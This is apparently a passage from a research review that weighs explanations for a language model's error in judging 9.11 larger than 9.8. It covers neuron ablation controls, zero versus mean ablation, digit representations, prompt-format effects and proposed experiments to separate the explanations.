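Neurons described as relating to climbing are a better control because they fired often on these questions. Removing them did not help, which counts against the idea that switching off any active group is enough to correct the error. The result is also slightly awkward for Transluce's explanation. American climbers grade routes 5.8, 5.9, 5.10, 5.11, so 5.11 comes after 5.8, as it does in Bible verses. If associations with this kind of numbering cause the error, we might expect the climbing neurons to contribute to it. Perhaps they have little influence on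 the answer even when they are active.

A comment on *Introducing Transluce* reports a corrected count of the letter r in "berry". This result fits both explanations, since the currency neurons may have been a misleading association or just one of several sources of interference.

A better control group would pair each Bible-verse neuron with one in the same layer that is about equally active on the same questions but has an unrelated description. If switching off this control group also raised accuracy to around 76%, interference would be the better explanation.

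### Neurons that serve both verses and number comparison

The Bible-verse neurons may also have a role that their descriptions omit. Some of them may respond to any two small numbers with punctuation between them and help the model order such pairs, whether verses, software versions or decimals. In that case, switching them off would correct the answer even if the model had never associated 9.11 with the Bible.

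This explanation is close to Transluce's, since in both the model orders decimals as if they were verses. The two differ on whether the Bible is involved. It is much less plausible that the neurons help the model compare decimals correctly, because accuracy rose when they were switched off.

A few dozen general-purpose ordering neurons among the 500 could plausibly account for most of the gain, since small circuits can control a behaviour, as Arora and colleagues showed with verb forms.

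Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that a model does not always use the neurons that best reveal a piece of information. They ranked the neurons of multilingual BERT, an older language model, by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense. Two rankings relied on classifiers trained to predict the attribute, and a third compared average activations, for example between past and present forms. Changing the top neurons in the third ranking affected the model's output more than changing those in the other two, although the third ranking was not the best for predicting the attribute.

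Antverg and Belinkov argue that changing the right neurons for an attribute should alter the model's predictions about that attribute and nothing else. Meng and colleagues did not report effects on other tasks, so nobody knows whether their repair meets this standard. One could test this directly by switching off the Bible-verse neurons and asking the model to order verses, software versions and whole numbers. If the model gets worse only at ordering verses, the neurons' descriptions are about right, but if it also gets worse at ordering versions, the neurons probably order pairs of numbers in general.

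### A preference for the shorter number

In all 1,280 questions, the right answer has one digit after the decimal point and the wrong answer has two. Accuracy would therefore rise just as much if the model ignored the size of the numbers and simply became more inclined to write the shorter one. The odds of choosing the shorter number rose from about 1.2 to 1 before the intervention to about 3.2 to 1 after it, but the accuracy figures alone don't show why. This objection follows from the design of the test and is not a published finding. There is no direct evidence that the model became more inclined to choose numbers for their length.

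It could easily have happened, though. Most verse numbers in a typical chapter have two digits. In the ninth chapter of John, for instance, 32 of the 41 verse numbers are 10 or higher. Neurons that are active on verses might therefore make two-digit tokens more likely after "9" and a punctuation mark. Switching these neurons off would then make "8" more likely relative to "11" at the token where the two answers differ, even if the model did not compare the numbers.

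The test does exclude another shortcut, choosing a number by its position in the question. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare rivers by length, cities by population, and so on. The order of the two options was the strongest shortcut in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. Meng and colleagues asked each question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first number would score 50%, and a stronger preference for one position could not have raised accuracy to 76%.

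Lehmann and colleagues dealt with shortcuts by balancing their questions. They selected a subset in which the larger item came first in half the cases and was the more famous one in half the cases, with every combination equally common. Half of their prompt templates asked for the lower value instead of the higher one. The same approach would work for decimals:

- **Pairs in which the longer number is larger**, such as 9.2 and 9.45. Here the decimal reading and the verse reading both favour 9.45, so the unaltered model should do well. A drop in accuracy after the deactivation would reveal a preference for shorter numbers.
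- **The original pairs with the question "Which is smaller?"** The right answer is now 9.11, and a model that reads the numbers as verses would answer 9.8. Removing verse associations should raise accuracy, whereas a preference for the shorter number should lower it.

The team found the concepts and measured their effect on the same questions, so it is unclear whether the repair works on other problems, such as decimals with three digits or 5.9 − 5.11. The combined group for verses, dates and phone versions may contain up to 1,500 neurons, compared with 500 in the random groups, in which case its result of 77% or 79% has no control of the same size.

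### What setting activations to zero does

A neuron may be active on all numbers and slightly more active on verses. Setting its activation to zero removes all of that activity, although only the extra activity is related to verses.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put this on a scale. They compare a neuron's activations on two paired prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and describe any replacement value v by

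λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the average of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the partner prompt minus the activation on the original. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original activation, at λ = 0 its activation is m on both prompts, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's activation.

If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on its partner, then m is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2. This reverses the difference between the prompts rather than just removing it, and takes the activation well below its value on either prompt. In Transluce's test, zeroing may also have put some neurons outside their normal range on questions about numbers, and the change in accuracy would then be weak evidence about verses.

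Switching off neurons also changes how later parts of the model behave. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model Transluce used, Ahmad and colleagues found a single neuron in layer 18 that carried about 53% of the total effect when the model judged statements true or false. A neuron in layer 23 worked slightly against the correct judgement in the unaltered model, but began to support it as the researchers weakened and then reversed the first neuron's signal. A score after deactivation therefore reflects both the loss of the chosen neurons and the response of later parts of the model, which can make those neurons look more or less important than they are.

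The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. A LessWrong post, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, describes a small experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Setting one attention head's output to zero reduced the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature by 57%, whereas setting the output to its average increased the activation by 7%. The experiment was a spare-time project on one layer and involved an attention head instead of neurons. For neurons with an average activation near zero, the two methods would give similar results.

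Meng and colleagues could check for such artefacts by repeating their test with each activation set to its average instead of zero, or to its value on a question that clearly involves decimals, such as a comparison of two prices. If accuracy still rose to about 76%, the choice of zero would not explain the gain.

### How the model represents digits

None of this explains why the model makes the error. The model may, for example, represent numbers in a form that makes decimals hard to compare, whether or not it associates them with anything else.

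Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes with whole numbers. When the model added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got a single digit wrong. They then asked it to compare numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens digit and 92% for the hundreds digit. If the model compared overall sizes, it should have made far more mistakes on 121 and 122 than on 121 and 921.

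Levy and Geva next trained probes, which are simple functions that try to read a quantity from a model's internal vectors. Each probe maps the vector at a number's last token to a point on a circle, where the digits 0 to 9 are spaced like the hours on a clock:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Separate probes for each digit together recovered the complete number 91% of the time, while a single circular probe for the whole value did so less than 1% of the time.

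To test whether the model uses these digits, the researchers altered the vectors while it completed sums such as "375 + 0 =". Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle adds 5 to it, ignoring any carry, so moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half. A random number would match only 0.1% of the time, so the digit representation clearly affects the answer. The many inexact results suggest that the model also stores the number in other ways.

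In 9.11, the token "11" would then stand for one ten and one unit, and in 9.8 the "8" would stand for eight units. Comparing the decimals correctly requires matching the 8 with the first 1, because both are tenths. If the model instead matches the digits from the right, as with whole numbers, 11 comes out larger than 8. This accounts for the error without reference to verses or dates. But a digit representation also contains everything needed for the correct comparison, so it doesn't explain why the model lines up the digits wrongly. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers and left fractions to future work.

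Ni attributes the error to tokenization, which would be a simpler version of this account. The Qwen example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* counts against Ni's explanation, and Levy and Geva found almost the same digit representation in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for every digit.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has trouble with numbers even in settings where Bible verses seem irrelevant. In *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it long lists of numbers and asked questions such as where the smallest number was in the list. The model picked the right answer from eight options 19.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The lists were several thousand tokens long, though, so part of the difficulty may have been finding the numbers.

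Other evidence suggests that poor representation is not the whole problem. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked the same Llama model to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The model answered correctly 55% of the time, but a probe on its internal vectors identified the larger number 95% of the time. The information was in the model but mostly didn't reach the answer. That would fit a competing influence such as a verse association, although Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may find information the model doesn't use.

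They also report that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 9.11 error, unless their test contained few pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, which have the same whole-number part but different numbers of decimal places.

### The format of the prompt

Sandoval studied the 9.11 error in the same model and found that it depended on the wording around the question. With "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model was wrong every time. With the official chat template, it was wrong in 95% or 100% of runs (the paper gives both figures). When only the word "Answer:" followed the question, it was always right. The model compared the same numbers in all three formats, so if these results are correct, an association between 9.11 and verses or September 11 cannot be enough to cause the error.

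Sandoval then saved the output of the attention heads in layer 10 during a run with the plain format and inserted it into a run with the question-and-answer format. The answer became correct in 1,000 of 1,000 runs. Inserting the question-and-answer output into a plain run produced the error, and inserting the plain output in layers 9 and 11 did not correct it. Attention output carries many kinds of information, so even a perfect repair would show where an important difference between the two runs lies, but not what that difference means.

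Sandoval also tried to correct the error through eight neurons from layers 7 to 15 that were more active in a failing format than in a working one. Neither suppressing them nor moving their activations towards the values from successful runs corrected the error. This is weak evidence about Transluce's repair, which involved 500 neurons selected by their descriptions.

The paper's evidence is much weaker than its numbers suggest:

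- **The runs are not independent.** Sandoval set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most likely token at every step. A thousand runs of the same prompt are then close to one observation repeated a thousand times.
- **Some percentages are impossible.** The paper says that each of several other models answered ten times, yet it gives error rates such as 85% and 95%.
- **The formats change.** An appendix gives the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that reliably works, although the main text reports that it always fails.
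- **The result hardly generalises.** Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. Only 9.8 and 9.11, and 10.9 and 10.11, showed the error, and the transplant repaired only the first of these pairs.
- **One measure cannot separate the answers.** To find where the runs diverge, Sandoval tracked the probability of the token "9", which begins both 9.8 and 9.11.

The paper's best-known claim is that even-numbered attention heads compare numbers and odd-numbered ones do not. Sandoval reports that transplanting any eight of the 16 even heads in layer 10 repairs the error, but transplanting seven or fewer, or any number of odd heads, never does. In the introduction, however, Sandoval says the repair needs all 32 heads.

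There are good reasons to doubt the claim. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, and a transformer's design does not give even and odd heads different roles. The paper also describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each. That comes to more than 6.5 million runs, too many for the four to five hours of computing time it reports.

There appears to be no independent replication or published criticism of the even-head claim. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from Sandoval's university, repeats the claim without a new test. It also reports a 60% improvement in accuracy, which may be a misreading of the paper. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that a transplant must replace.

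The idea that format matters is more credible than the claims about layer 10 and even heads, since line breaks also changed GPT-5's success rate on a similar problem. Those claims need an independent test before they can support any explanation of the error.

### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations could hold at once. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The results suggest that models add up rough cues, mainly which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, instead of converting both quantities exactly. For close comparisons, the direction of these two cues explained 76% of the variation in one Qwen model's preferences, while the true difference between the quantities explained 2%.

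Decimal places work much like units. Comparing 9.8 with 9.11 means comparing 8 tenths with 11 hundredths, so the larger numeral again goes with the smaller unit. In Llama, verse associations, wrongly matched digits and the prompt format could each add to the preference for 9.11. Removing one influence would then correct only the questions on which the others were weak, which is consistent with the repair leaving about half of the errors. Sasaki and colleagues did not test Llama or numbers without units, so this explanation is only a plausible extension of their results.

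The explanations of the repair make different predictions, and three experiments would separate every pair of them. The entries give the expected change in accuracy after the deactivation:

| Explanation | Switch off equally active, unrelated neurons and ask which number is bigger | Switch off Bible-verse neurons and ask which number is smaller | Switch off Bible-verse neurons and ask which software version is later |
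|---|---|---|---|
| Associations with verses | No gain | Gain | Little change |
| Interference from many concepts | Gain | Gain | Little change or gain |
| Neurons that order pairs of numbers in general | No gain | Gain | Loss |
| Preference for the shorter number | No gain | Loss | Loss |

The error might also come from how the model represents digits or from the prompt format, and these explanations need different tests. Comparing numbers such as 200.8 and 200.11 would help show whether the model matches digits wrongly or associates the numbers with verses, because no book of the Bible has 200 chapters and no month is numbered 200. If the model made the error as often with these numbers, and switching off the Bible-verse neurons no longer helped, wrongly matched digits would be the more likely cause.

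Researchers could test the role of format by measuring the activity of the Bible-verse neurons in a format that produces the error and in one that doesn't. Equal activity in both would mean that these neurons cannot cause the error by themselves. If they were much less active when the model answered correctly, the format might work by strengthening or weakening the verse association, and the two explanations would describe different stages of the same process.
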